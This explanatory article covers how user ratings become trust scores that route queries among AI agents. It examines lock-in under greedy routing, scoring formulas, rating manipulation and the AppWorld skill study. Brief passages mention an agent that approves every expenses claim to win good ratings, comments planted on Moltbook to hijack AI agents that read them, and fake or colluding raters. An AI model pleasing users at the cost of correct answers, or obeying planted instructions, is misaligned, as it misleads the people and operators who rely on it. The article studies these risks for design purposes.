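# Trust scores built from user ratings that decide which AI agent answers a query, and their feedback loops

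## How ratings become routing decisions, and how the loop closes

A trust score is a number that estimates how often an AI agent's answers are good. An agent here is any AI system that can take a query or a task, whether it is a bare language model or one with instructions and tools. When several agents could answer the same query, a component called the router picks one. Some routers pick by trust score, and some trust scores come from users, who press thumbs up or thumbs down, give stars, or vote between two answers.

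*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that no single model is best on every prompt and that prices and quality shift over time, so a large system has to decide which model to call for each query. User ratings seem a natural basis for that decision because they cost almost nothing to collect, arrive continuously, and concern the questions people actually ask. But only the agent that receives a query can be rated on it, and earlier ratings determined which agent that was, so current scores influence the evidence used to calculate later ones.

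### The cycle

A company might give its staff a single chat assistant backed by four specialist agents. One handles IT problems, and another handles contracts. Agents A and B, which come from different vendors, both handle travel and expenses.

An employee asks whether she can claim a hotel breakfast. The router classifies this as an expenses question, which leaves A and B as candidates. It looks up their trust scores and sends the question to the agent with the higher one. Always choosing the agent with the highest current score is called greedy routing. The employee reads the agent's answer and presses thumbs up, thumbs down or, quite possibly, neither. If she votes, the system adds her vote to that agent's record and recomputes its score. The router then uses the updated scores for the next expenses question, which may come from somebody else a minute later.

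vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source router that accepts user feedback, works this way. Its *Model Selection Overview* recommends that operators who have such feedback use Elo, the chess rating scheme in which a win raises a player's rating and a loss lowers it. In the documentation's worked example, one model is rated 1531 after five wins and one loss, another 1501 after three wins and two losses, and the smallest 1468 after losing its only two comparisons. The router selects the model rated 1531.

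The employee rated only A's answer. Nobody knows what B would have replied to the same question, or whether she would have liked it better. This is called bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who learns only what the machine he played pays out. Wei and colleagues point out that most routers are trained under easier conditions, on datasets in which every candidate model has answered every prompt and every answer has a grade. Once deployed, such a router gets a result only from the model it called.

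### The simplest score

How should a system turn thumbs into a number? The raw share of good ratings is a poor start, because an agent with one thumb up would stand at 100%. A common fix assumes that before any ratings arrive, every possible quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). Bayes' rule then gives the expected quality after s good ratings out of n:

score = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

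In effect, each agent starts with two imaginary ratings, one good and one bad, so an untried agent scores 1/2. A good first rating raises the score to 2/3, and a bad one lowers it to 1/3. After 100 ratings, 70 of them good, the score is 71/102, or 0.696, and the imaginary ratings barely affect it.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed this formula in *The Beta Reputation System* for online markets, where buyers had to judge sellers they had never met. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8. The score is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each level of quality is given the counts of good and bad outcomes. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, still uses the formula. It starts every agent from the same uniform prior and takes the same mean, but its raters are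 also AI agents.

The mean does not reflect the width of the curve, so a greedy router treats an agent with one good rating out of one the same as an agent with 199 good ratings out of 298. Both score exactly 2/3.

### How the better agent disappears

Suppose agent A gives a good answer 70% of the time, agent B does so 80% of the time, and employees rate honestly. The company tries each agent on one question, which can turn out four ways, and then routes greedily.

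| First ratings | Chance | Score of A | Score of B | What greedy routing does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A up, B up | 56% | 2/3 | 2/3 | Breaks the tie at random |
| A up, B down | 14% | 2/3 | 1/3 | Sends every query to A |
| A down, B up | 24% | 1/3 | 2/3 | Sends every query to B |
| A down, B down | 6% | 1/3 | 1/3 | Breaks the tie at random |

The 14% case (0.7 × 0.2) is the bad one. A's score is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, so A gets the queries that follow. B's score can't change while B gets no queries, so B will be chosen again only if A's score falls to 1/3.

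We can find the probability of that by tracking the difference D = 3(s + 1) − (n + 2), which is 0 when A's score equals 1/3. After A's one good rating, D is 3. Each further rating is good with probability 0.7, which raises D by 2, or bad with probability 0.3, which lowers D by 1. D therefore follows a random walk, and B gets another chance if D ever reaches 0.

Let r be the probability that the walk ever gets one step below where it now stands. Either the next rating is bad, which does it at once, or the next rating is good, and the walk must then come down three steps:

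r = 0.3 + 0.7r³

The solutions between 0 and 1 are r = 1 and r ≈ 0.324. D rises by 1.1 per rating on average, so a descent is not certain and r is the smaller value. Getting from 3 to 0 takes three such descents, so the probability is r³, about 3.4%. In the other 96.6% of these starts, B never receives another query.

Most of the 3.4% comes from A getting three bad ratings in a row right after the trial, which happens 2.7% of the time. If A stays ahead through its early ratings, B has almost no chance of catching up. Once A has 14 good ratings out of 20, the chance that its score ever falls to B's level is about five in a trillion, and even that would only produce a tie, which B may lose.

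In this state, called lock-in, an agent keeps its lead because its rivals no longer receive the queries that could correct their scores. Here, lock-in lowers quality by 10 percentage points, so at 1,000 expenses questions a month, users lose 100 good answers each month, indefinitely. The standard measure of this loss is regret, the total quality a router loses compared with always choosing the best agent. Regret grows linearly with the number of queries under lock-in, but only logarithmically with good routing algorithms.

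A's score settles at an accurate 70% and B's stays at 33%. To an operator checking the dashboard, the router would seem to be working sensibly, because it favours the agent with about twice the score.

One trial question each is too few, but asking ten each reduces the risk by only about a quarter. The chance that A leaves the trial ahead and never gives up the lead falls from 13.5% to about 10%. After ten questions each, A is still ahead about 22% of the time, but it later loses many of those leads because its score drifts down towards 0.7 and B may have finished its trial above that.

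Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved the general version in *Bandit Social Learning*. In their setting, each customer reads all earlier reviews of two products, buys whichever looks better and leaves a review. Customers who trust the plain averages collectively behave exactly like a greedy router. When the two products are close in quality, the probability that nobody ever buys the better one is at least of the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of initial reviews per product, so halving this lower bound takes four times as many initial reviews. The proof relies on the better option doing badly in its trial and the running average of the worse one never dipping below a certain level afterwards. Both events occur in the example above; they are independent, and neither is very rare. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) uses a similar pair of events to show that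 a greedy algorithm can get stuck even when the qualities of the options are linked in a known way, so that a result for one carries information about another.

A router can also fail to try a new agent at all. Suppose an operator's prior gives agent A an expected quality of 0.75 and newcomer B 0.65, and is right on average across many such pairs. Banihashem and colleagues show that, with no trial ratings, the probability that B never receives a query is at least the difference between the two, 10%. B is the better agent in some of these cases.

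Letting users try another agent when the first disappoints is not enough to solve this problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models users who each make several consecutive choices, as when someone makes a few attempts at a CV and keeps the best. This gives each user a selfish reason to experiment. But for any fixed number of choices per user, the group still abandons the better option with positive probability, and average regret still grows linearly.

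These results are limited to a model with two options, fixed qualities and a complete public history. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found that a greedy algorithm can beat a standard exploring one when there are very many options and relatively little time, because it drops options that disappoint and tries others in their place. Greedy choice also does well under strong assumptions when the cases vary enough and quality depends on their features in a simple way. Neither exception covers the expenses assistant, which has two agents, years of queries, and one overall score for each agent.

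### Three sources of trouble

Lock-in can happen even when every vote is honest and unbiased. In the example, every employee rated accurately, but lock-in still occurred because data was missing on the agent that the router did not choose.

Missing data can also mislead when both agents keep working. If the router learned early on to give B the difficult questions, B will get worse ratings than A even if it is just as good. For each question, the log holds only the answer from the agent the router chose. Ratings are also scarce, because many users never vote. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied a router that can observe feedback on only a small number m of its prompts. They proved a bound on its regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving the bound takes four times as much feedback. If the router sees only the chosen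 model's result instead of every model's, the bound is multiplied by the square root of the number of models, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it doubles with four models.

Central routing can worsen the shortage. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the use of one hiring algorithm by many firms against most objections, but they concede that it tends to favour "known quantities" over candidates about whom there is more uncertainty. Firms with different algorithms try out more kinds of people. Something similar should happen inside a company. Staff who have their own favourite agents would keep several in use, but a single greedy router would end that variety, as would having all staff consult the same published scores.

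Published scores create a different problem because they can influence the raters. Jøsang and Ismail add up the votes of different people, and they note that this requires the votes to be independent. Suppose that two expenses agents, A and B, would get 70% and 80% good ratings without any badge. The assistant then puts a "top rated" badge on whichever agent leads, and the badge turns half of all would-be thumbs down into thumbs up. If A starts with the badge, it gets 85% good ratings and keeps the badge, even if B is tested fairly and often. B would also keep the badge if it started with it, with 90% against A's 70%. In this invented case, the initial ranking sustains itself even when no data is missing.

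Ratings can also measure the wrong thing. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for companies that run agents, classes thumbs and star ratings as subjective perception, separate from business results and from signs of whether users found what they needed (abandoned tasks, retries, requests for a human). An expenses agent that approves every claim will please employees, even if the accounts department later objects. Some routers infer satisfaction from the conversation itself. In an example from LiteLLM, software that lets programs call many different models, a user asks for code, reports that it worked and adds "thanks!", and that turn counts as a satisfaction signal that shifts later routing. The code worked in this example, but many users say thank you before running anything, so thanks alone don't show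 that an answer was good.

Ratings can also come from the wrong people. Jøsang and Ismail describe an old case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for more than $135,000. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by praising each other and making some honest sales first. Ratings of AI agents can be faked too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined registries built on ERC-8004, a protocol for listing AI agents and their feedback on public blockchains. One reviewer had left as many as 1,181 feedback records on a single agent, and most of the feedback was not tied to a verifiable transaction. The protocol's built-in summary is a plain average, and a single record was enough to fabricate a reputation. That record cost about a quarter of a US cent on one network and five and a half cents on the most expensive. *TrustFlow* (2026), a proposal for ranking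 agents in large marketplaces, rejects star ratings partly because they are easy to game and don't show which field an agent is good in. Fake reviewers are less of a risk for a company assistant that requires staff logins, but its ratings can still be skewed if the sales team votes on everything and the legal team never votes.

More data fixes only the problem of missing ratings, and only if it covers the agents that lack them. Under greedy routing, another 10,000 queries give users 10,000 more chances to rate A and none to rate B. The router has to explore, which means deliberately sending some queries to agents whose quality is still uncertain. If B then keeps receiving queries, its score converges on its true share of good ratings. However, a score built from many votes approaches the average vote, whatever the votes measure. If a badge inflates the votes, the score approaches the inflated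 figure, and if they reward agreeable answers, it approaches a measure of agreeableness. More votes reduce the uncertainty around the score without correcting these errors. Added records can also come from a single person, as the 1,181 from one reviewer did.

### Updating at once or after review

Every operator of such a system has to choose whether scores change with each vote or only after someone has reviewed the change.

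Several products update their routing during use. Not Diamond's *Personalized routing with feedback* describes a commercial router that uses thumbs up and down to adjust its choices for each user in real time. The developers of vLLM Semantic Router recommend their Elo option to operators who want "online learning without retraining", but warn that ratings need enough comparisons to stabilize and that every new model starts with the same rating regardless of ability. LiteLLM's adaptive router relies on the operator's own quality tiers for roughly the first ten requests per model, then on observed performance. In July, Dholakia (2026) announced in *Auto Router v2* that the company was merging the adaptive router into a single router that also sorts queries by complexity.

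Updating scores quickly limits the harm when an agent gets worse. Suppose B has 80 good ratings out of 100, and then its vendor ships a faulty update, after which only 40% of its new ratings are good. If A's score is 0.70, continuous scoring takes about 32 more ratings to bring B below A. At 40 ratings a day, that is less than a day of bad answers. A company that revises its scores weekly could keep sending queries to B until the end of the week. AWS warns that operators who rely only on periodic manual reviews can miss a decline for weeks. In the same guidance, AWS also says that the step teams most often skip is validation, which checks that a change really improved the agent.

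The alternative is a score snapshot, a fixed and numbered version of all the trust scores that the router uses until someone approves a new one. The router of Wei, Yang and colleagues takes a similar approach. It samples among models during training, but in service it always picks the one it rates highest for the query and doesn't learn further. A reviewer who compares two snapshots can see information that the router doesn't use. In the lock-in example, she would find that A's lead comes from comparing one vote with one other, and she could refuse to act on it. She could also notice a burst of praise from a single account, or ask the accounts department about the breakfasts.

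She cannot read ratings that nobody gave. A snapshot fixes each agent's score and its exposure, meaning its share of the queries. If the approved version sends B no queries, B will get no new ratings and will still have its one thumbs-down at the next review.

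## Two scoring formulas and how they treat an agent with few ratings

In the expenses example, a single thumbs-down lowered agent B's score from 1/2 to 1/3, and it was never chosen again. A designer can reduce the effect of a single vote by giving the starting value more weight. Two systems described in 2026 do this. One scores notes that a company's coding agents share, and the other, Cairn, scores data sources, tools and agents.

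### A Bayesian average for shared notes

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system used by some teams at SAP, the German business-software company. When a coding agent records something it has learned about an in-house tool, the system asks the developer for permission to share it, rewrites it as a question and answer, and offers it to other agents. By 22 July 2026, the system had produced 1,144 such notes.

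Each note has a trust score from 0 to 10. Four of the points don't depend on votes: two for a worked example, one for stated caveats and one for recency, which lasts in full for 30 days and then shrinks to nothing at two years. Votes from agents are worth up to four points and votes from people up to two. For each group of voters, the system multiplies the maximum by a Bayesian average:

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

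Here v is the number of votes, R the share of them that are upvotes, C the prior mean and m the prior weight. The formula adds m imaginary votes with an average of C to the real ones. With C = 0.5 and m = 2, it becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), the formula from the expenses example. SAP's system also uses C = 0.5, but sets m to 10 for agent votes and 3 for human votes.

A recent note with an example and caveats has four fixed points and gets half of the six voting points before anyone votes, so it starts at 7.0. If three agents and one person then vote for it, the agents' average becomes (3 + 5)/(3 + 10) = 0.615, worth 2.46 points, and the human average becomes (1 + 1.5)/(1 + 3) = 0.625, worth 1.25. The total rises by only 0.71, to 7.71. The first human vote adds 0.25 points and the first agent vote 0.18, although the human component is worth half as much, because the human prior counts as three votes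 and the agent prior as ten.

The damping works in both directions. If the note is wrong, ten agents have to vote it down, with nobody voting for it, before its score falls from 7.0 to 6.0. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that the system can serve a wrong but plausible note before enough negative votes arrive. The fixed points also prevent the note from falling below 4 while it is recent, however many downvotes it gets. They keep a recent note with neither an example nor caveats from reaching 7, however many upvotes it gets, so an untested note with both will always outscore it.

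This system scores notes and shows each note's score to the coding assistant that retrieves it. The arithmetic would be the same for an agent that answers expenses questions. Nobody has yet calibrated SAP's scores against success on coding tasks, so it is unknown whether a higher score means better work.

### Cairn: decay and shrinkage

Cairn is a reputation service whose raters are AI agents. An agent can look up what others found before it uses a tool, a data source or another agent, and can submit a rating with evidence afterwards. It can also search the reasons that raters gave. In the developers' tests, this search placed the right entry among the first five results 34% of the time when the entry's record was mostly negative, and 72% of the time otherwise. Reports of failure resemble a description of a task less than reports of success do, so an agent may find no warning even when one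 exists.

Cairn uses a beta model like that of Jøsang and Ismail, with two changes. Ratings lose weight continuously as they age (time decay), and the score moves away from its starting value only as far as the amount of evidence justifies (confidence shrinkage). The developers give one case: three perfect or three terrible reviews, each counted at half weight, produce a confidence of 0.33 and move the score by at most 0.07. The following version reproduces both figures. Let g be the remaining weight of the good ratings and w that of all ratings:

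mean = (g + 1) / (w + 2)

confidence = w / (w + 3)

score = 0.5 + confidence × (mean − 0.5)

Three half-weight reviews have a total weight of w = 1.5, which gives a confidence of 1.5/4.5 = 0.33. If all three are perfect, the mean is 2.5/3.5 = 0.714 and the score is 0.571.

Suppose an agent has eight good and two bad ratings, all new, and a rating loses half its weight every 30 days. The mean is 9/12 = 0.75, the confidence is 10/13 = 0.77, and the score is 0.69. After 30 days without a new rating, the good ratings have a total weight of four and the bad ones a total weight of one. The mean falls to 5/7 and the confidence to 5/8, so the score drops to 0.63. If the agent then gets one bad rating, the weight of good ratings g is 4 and the total weight w is 6. The mean becomes 5/8, the confidence 6/9, and the score 0.58. Without decay, the score after the same bad rating would be 0.65.

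The table shows the score each method gives an agent that has received only good ratings, all of them fresh and at full weight. For SAP's system, it shows B before conversion into points.

| Good ratings in a row | Uniform prior (m = 2) | SAP, human votes (m = 3) | SAP, agent votes (m = 10) | Cairn, as reconstructed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
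| 10 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Cairn's rule starts out as cautious as a prior weight of ten, but its grip loosens sooner.

### What caution costs

A heavy prior also holds back newcomers that deserve a high score. Suppose a new agent answers well 90% of the time and the incumbent's score is 0.80. If the newcomer starts at 0.5, the number of ratings it needs to catch up is about three times the prior weight, which is 30 ratings at a weight of ten and nine at a weight of three. An operator could instead start newcomers at the average score of existing agents. If that average is 0.75, the good newcomer needs only five ratings even at a weight of ten, but a poor newcomer also starts at 0.75 and its score stays too high until its own ratings outweigh the prior.

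In *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design*, Ma, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in a simulated marketplace, with product quality based on viewing data from a video platform. They called a market unfair if equally good products received very different shares of the purchases. Moving from plain averages to a light prior reduced this unfairness by 30%, but it also reduced efficiency, meaning how well buyers found the good products, by 10%. Early luck still mattered under the light prior. Among the best products, those that pleased all of their first four buyers went on to sell more than six times as often as those that pleased only one. The heaviest prior erased this difference, but only because buyers were choosing almost at random among the five products on offer, and regret nearly tripled.

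Decay makes a score respond faster when an agent's quality changes, but it also discards valid evidence. In the earlier example of a faulty update, agent B's score took about 32 new ratings to fall below A's. If the old ratings had already lost half their weight, about 15 would have been enough. However, an agent that gets ten ratings per half-life never accumulates more than the weight of about 15 ratings, however long it serves. The standard error of its share of good ratings then stays at about eight percentage points, nearly as large as the difference between agents A and B. This would affect an agent for contracts, which few people consult, more than one for expenses.

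### Dishonest raters

Cairn's developers tested their scoring against simulated raters who lied, colluded, or hid among honest ones. They conclude that shrinkage limits how far such raters can push a score, but still regard fake identities as a fundamental threat.

Under the Bayesian average, a larger prior weight makes collusion harder only where extra accounts are hard to get. To lift an unrated agent from 0.5 to 0.8, colluders need 1.5 upvotes for each unit of prior weight, so raising the weight from two to ten raises the number of accounts they need from three to 15. This is a serious obstacle in a company where each employee has one login. SAP's system accepts one vote per identity and note in each channel, which stops repeat voting from a single account, though Dhanyamraju and Raghav say that coordinated abuse still needs monitoring. On a public network where accounts are almost free,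 15 are no harder to get than three. A formula that only counts votes also can't detect camouflage, in which a rater votes honestly for months and then starts to lie.

Another approach is to make false evidence expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores services using payments from AI agents instead of ratings, drawing on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. A buyer's score for an unfamiliar service depends on whether it shares customers with the services the buyer already pays. Fake accounts can pay each other for the cost of transaction fees, but to count as shared customers they have to spend real money at services they don't control. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the scores cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, against 0.9% for a standard method that recommends what similar customers bought. *Anduin* also ranked the buyer's next choice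 of service first 23.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. However, an agent may keep paying for a mediocre service, and a company assistant whose agents are free to staff produces no payment record.

Honest raters make mistakes too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where AI merchants write their own product listings and the platform sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Their penalty is proportional to

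(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r the merchant's reputation from 0 to 1, and τ a tolerance set just above the rate of mistaken complaints. With their τ of about 0.075, a merchant with 5% complaints loses nothing. The factor with λ (about 3.6) makes the same excess cost a merchant with a reputation of 0.9 roughly two and a half times as much as one with 0.2. The reason is that buyers check trusted sellers less, so the same dishonesty produces fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues assumed the size of this effect and did not measure it. If users are similarly less watchful with a highly rated agent, its thumbs-downs understate its errors, and neither SAP's formula nor Cairn's corrects for that.

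### Moltbook: votes with almost no information

A prior can reduce the influence of votes, but it can't make them informative. Cairn's developers examined whether votes reflect quality on Moltbook, which *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes as a Reddit-style platform restricted to AI agents, launched in January 2026. They sampled about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters and had the language model Gemma-4-31B grade the 14,966 comments against a rubric. An agent's average grade had almost no correlation with its upvotes (r = 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) or with its karma, the site's measure of reputation (r = 0.02). Median karma was 117 among agents with low grades and 116 among those with high grades.

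The correlation of 0.03 between quality and votes mainly reflects a lack of votes, rather than poor judgement by the voters. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 97.3% of Moltbook comments have no upvotes. The routine that keeps the agents active prompts them to comment but never explicitly to vote. The agent with the most karma, 235,000, had published four posts. The voters were also AI agents, so the result can't be applied to employees' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it shows that a platform can display a reputation for every agent while collecting almost no evidence about most of them.

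A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet, regraded 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (r = 0.85), least so on middling ones. The grades are therefore repeatable across two models, but checking whether they are correct would require a comparison with human grades or with results on real tasks, because both models may favour the same style of argument. The judge can recognise what is visible in a comment, such as advertising, missing reasoning, or text planted to hijack the agents that read it (it flagged 18 such attempts), but three comments can't show whether an agent would get an expenses rule right. The low-graded agents scored 0.73 for good faith and only 0.23 for quality of reasoning, so a low grade mostly meant a lazy comment.

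### Damping and lock-in

A greedy router uses only the order of the scores. If two agents have the same number of ratings, the one with more good ratings scores higher at every prior weight m, because the prior narrows the gap without reversing it. So if A's first rating is a thumbs-up and B's is a thumbs-down, A gets the next query whether m is 2 or 1,000.

A's lead takes longer to become safe under a heavier prior. The probability that A's score ever falls to B's is 3.4% at a prior weight of two and about 7.1% at weight ten, and it does not exceed 7.9% at any weight. Once A has 14 good ratings out of 20, its chance of ever losing the lead is roughly one in 100,000 at weight ten, compared with five in a trillion at weight two. B is still shut out for good in more than 92% of these starts, however heavy the prior. Banihashem and colleagues extended their proof of lock-in to beta priors of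 any fixed strength. Their proven lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks as the prior grows heavier relative to the initial ratings, but never reaches zero.

Ma and colleagues' marketplace avoided this trap because its buyers didn't always choose the product with the highest estimated quality. Each buyer drew a random value from the plausible range for each product's quality and bought the product with the highest draw, so products with poor early ratings still sold occasionally.

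With decay, B's thumbs-down fades and its score drifts back to 0.5, but A's score stays near 0.7, and B gets a query only if A's score falls to 0.5. If A's remaining ratings have a total weight of about ten, that happens within roughly a hundred ratings, but the score is then too unstable to distinguish a 70% agent from an 80% one. If the total weight is 100, it takes hundreds of millions of ratings. B would return sooner if the prior mean were above A's score, because every neglected agent would then drift back into first place, which is a way of exploring.

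Banihashem and colleagues also found that regret grows only logarithmically if a small, fixed share of users are optimists, who judge each product by the top of its plausible range, and that range is wide enough. This holds even when everyone else is greedy or pessimistic. After one thumbs-down, B's plausible range still extends well above 0.7.

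## One score per agent or one per skill: the AppWorld study

After one thumbs-down, the router has almost no evidence of how well agent B answers expenses questions. But B also books travel, and the router may have dozens of results from that work. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) ask when a router should keep a separate trust score for each skill, and how much a record in one skill should count towards another.

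A single score per agent uses all the evidence but doesn't show the agent's strengths and weaknesses. A separate score for each skill does show them, but each score is based on fewer results. Xia and Wang study this trade-off with tasks that a program marks as solved or failed, so the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Borrowing results from other skills

Their score for agent i in skill k is a weighted average:

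score(i, k) = Σ W(k, j) × n(i, j) × o(i, j) / Σ W(k, j) × n(i, j)

Both sums run over all skills j. Here n(i, j) is the number of results agent i has in skill j, o(i, j) is their average on a scale from 0 to 1, and W(k, j) is the weight of a result in skill j when the router scores skill k. A result in k always has weight 1. In the basic version, a result in a related skill has weight β, the coupling strength, and a result in an unrelated skill has weight 0. With β = 0.1, ten travel bookings count as much as one expenses question when the router scores the expenses skill.

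If β is 0, the expenses score is the plain average of the agent's expenses results. If every weight is 1, every skill gets the same global score, which is the average of all the agent's results.

Suppose B handles 80% of expenses questions and 60% of travel bookings well, and has 4 results in expenses and 40 in travel. The table shows how the weight given to each travel result affects B's expenses score. Bias is the average error, the standard deviation measures how much the score varies by chance, and the typical error is the root-mean-square error, which combines the two.

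| Weight of a travel result | Average score | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error | Typical error with 40 expenses results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate scores) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 1 (one global score) | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The separate score is right on average, but with four results it has an 18% chance of being 0.5 or lower. The global score varies little but is consistently too low. Borrowing with a weight of 0.1 does better than either. Once B has 40 expenses results, borrowing makes almost no difference, and the global score is clearly the worst.

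Bias that affects every agent equally does no harm, because the order of the scores stays the same. If all agents were 20 points weaker at travel and had the same numbers of results, borrowing would lower all their expenses scores by the same amount. Bias causes mistakes when an agent that is good at travel is bad at expenses.

### When borrowing helps

Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills, split into two groups of related skills, and ran 500 trials for each combination of settings. They measured regret as the gap in true quality between the best agent for a skill and the agent the router chose, averaged over the skills. When the agents differed strongly and had one result in each skill, regret was 0.176 with separate scores and 0.107 with borrowing. When they varied β, the strength of borrowing, regret fell from 0.160 to 0.109 by the time β reached 0.1. Larger values reduced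 it hardly any further, so they used 0.1 from then on.

The advantage depended on the conditions. One global score was good enough when the simulated agents were much alike, and separate averages were accurate without borrowing when each agent had plenty of results in every skill. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing lowered the router's quality by 0.018. The fixed version of the formula was also given the groupings of related skills, which an operator might not know.

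An adaptive version uses the data to decide how much to borrow between skills. For each pair of skills, it calculates the correlation across agents, that is, whether agents that do well in one also tend to do well in the other. It multiplies β by that correlation if it is positive, and doesn't borrow if it is negative. In the simulation, this version never did worse than separate scores, even with unrelated skills.

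### Fourteen agents and seven apps

For real data, Xia and Wang used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps. They downloaded the published records of 14 agents, which combined four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeekCoder and LLaMA3-70B) with four scaffolds, the software around a model that organises its planning and actions. Each agent had attempted the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang treated each task's main app as its skill, which gave seven skills and an average of 24 results per agent for each skill.

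*AppWorld-UL* (2026), an extension of the benchmark, explains that each task starts from a prepared database and that unit tests, short programs that check for specific outcomes, examine the changes after the agent finishes. If the task is to buy a shirt in a certain colour and size, a test can check whether the right order exists, so the agent gets no credit for merely claiming that it placed the order.

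| Choice of agent | Mean score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| The best agent for each task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

The best agent for phone tasks ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The best agents for the payment app Venmo and for Spotify both ran on GPT-4o, but with different scaffolds. Choosing an agent by app raised the mean score by 0.041, about a fifth of the gain from a perfect choice for every task.

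The choices in all three rows were made with every result already known, and none used borrowing. With 24 results per agent and app, borrowing would have had little left to improve. The evidence that borrowing helps therefore comes only from the simulation, and AppWorld supports only the simpler idea of choosing by skill.

Even that support is weaker than the table suggests, because the same tasks were used both to pick the best agent for each app and to score it. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) criticises studies that pick the best model for each prompt on the same grounds, since the highest of several noisy results is, on average, too high. Picking an agent for each app has a milder form of this problem. If three equally good agents with no specialisation each solved half their tasks, independently of each other, choosing by app would still show a gain of about five percentage points,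 close to AppWorld's gain of 5.4 points in tasks solved. AppWorld's agents all attempted the same tasks, so their results are probably correlated, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it.

Xia and Wang repeated the analysis separately on the easy, medium and hard tasks, and on a harder set of 380 tasks. Choosing agents by app gained between 0.059 and 0.089 within the three difficulty levels, but only 0.010 on the harder set. They explain the pattern by how closely agents' scores on different apps are correlated, since there are fewer specialists where agents that are good with one app are also good with the others. But the difficulty levels have only nine to 12 results per agent and app, while the harder set has 47.5. Luck would also produce the largest gains in the smallest samples, where random errors would lower the measured correlations too. Choosing the agents on half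 the tasks and scoring them on the other half would show how much of the gain is real.

The AppWorld agents also run on models from 2024. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) examined a similar question with 14 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Lee tested them twice on 294 questions of seven types, and 5.37% of the results changed between runs despite identical settings. Counting only answers that were right both times, the best single model solved 245 questions, and at least one other model solved 29 of those it missed. Assigning one fixed model to each type of question would have recovered 21 of the 29. Lee warns that this figure, too, comes from choosing the models and scoring them on the same questions.

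That is a far larger share than in AppWorld, but a bigger test had a result similar to AppWorld's. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routers on 33 models and 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that, on average, the best single model scored 68.0, the best model for each dataset 73.1 and the best model for each question 91.6. Choosing by dataset thus recovered about a fifth of the possible gain. The best actual router scored only 71.9, so a simple table listing the best model for each dataset would have beaten it. *LLMRouterBench* suggests that much of routers' gain may come from distinguishing broad fields such as mathematics and code. If so, a score for each skill could capture most of that gain.

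### When people rate the answers

Xia and Wang exclude writing, summaries and translation because no program can check them and the only signal is a user's opinion. They argue that when a program can check the result, routing on that check is always better than routing on ratings that people can manipulate. An operator can check a hotel booking this way, but often has only user ratings to judge an explanation of the expenses policy.

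Ratings can support a separate score for each skill. *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets* (Kokkodis and Ipeirotis, 2016) analysed more than a million completed jobs on oDesk, a marketplace for remote freelancers. Models that used a worker's ratings by type of job were up to 25% more accurate than baselines built on the feedback. This is evidence that ratings in one type of work help predict later ratings, but ratings can differ from the true quality of the work, which was hidden.

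User ratings can differ greatly from task success. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people read 150 conversations in which AI agents served simulated retail and airline customers. The raters did not know whether the agents had completed the tasks. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%), so a good rating did not help predict success. The raters largely agreed with one another, so carelessness doesn't explain this result. In a separate set of mathematics tutoring sessions, 38.7% of those that people rated at least eight out of ten ended in a wrong answer.

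The raters in the retail and airline test were reading other people's conversations, so they may have judged less accurately than an employee would judge her own hotel booking. If the room doesn't exist, she will find out, but probably after she has given the agent a thumbs up. Access to evidence also made a difference for AI judges. When a judge could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions, 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that set. But this judge still ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs whose true success rates differed by less than ten percentage points. If the gains in AppWorld are typical, a router that chooses by skill will often have to choose between agents this close.

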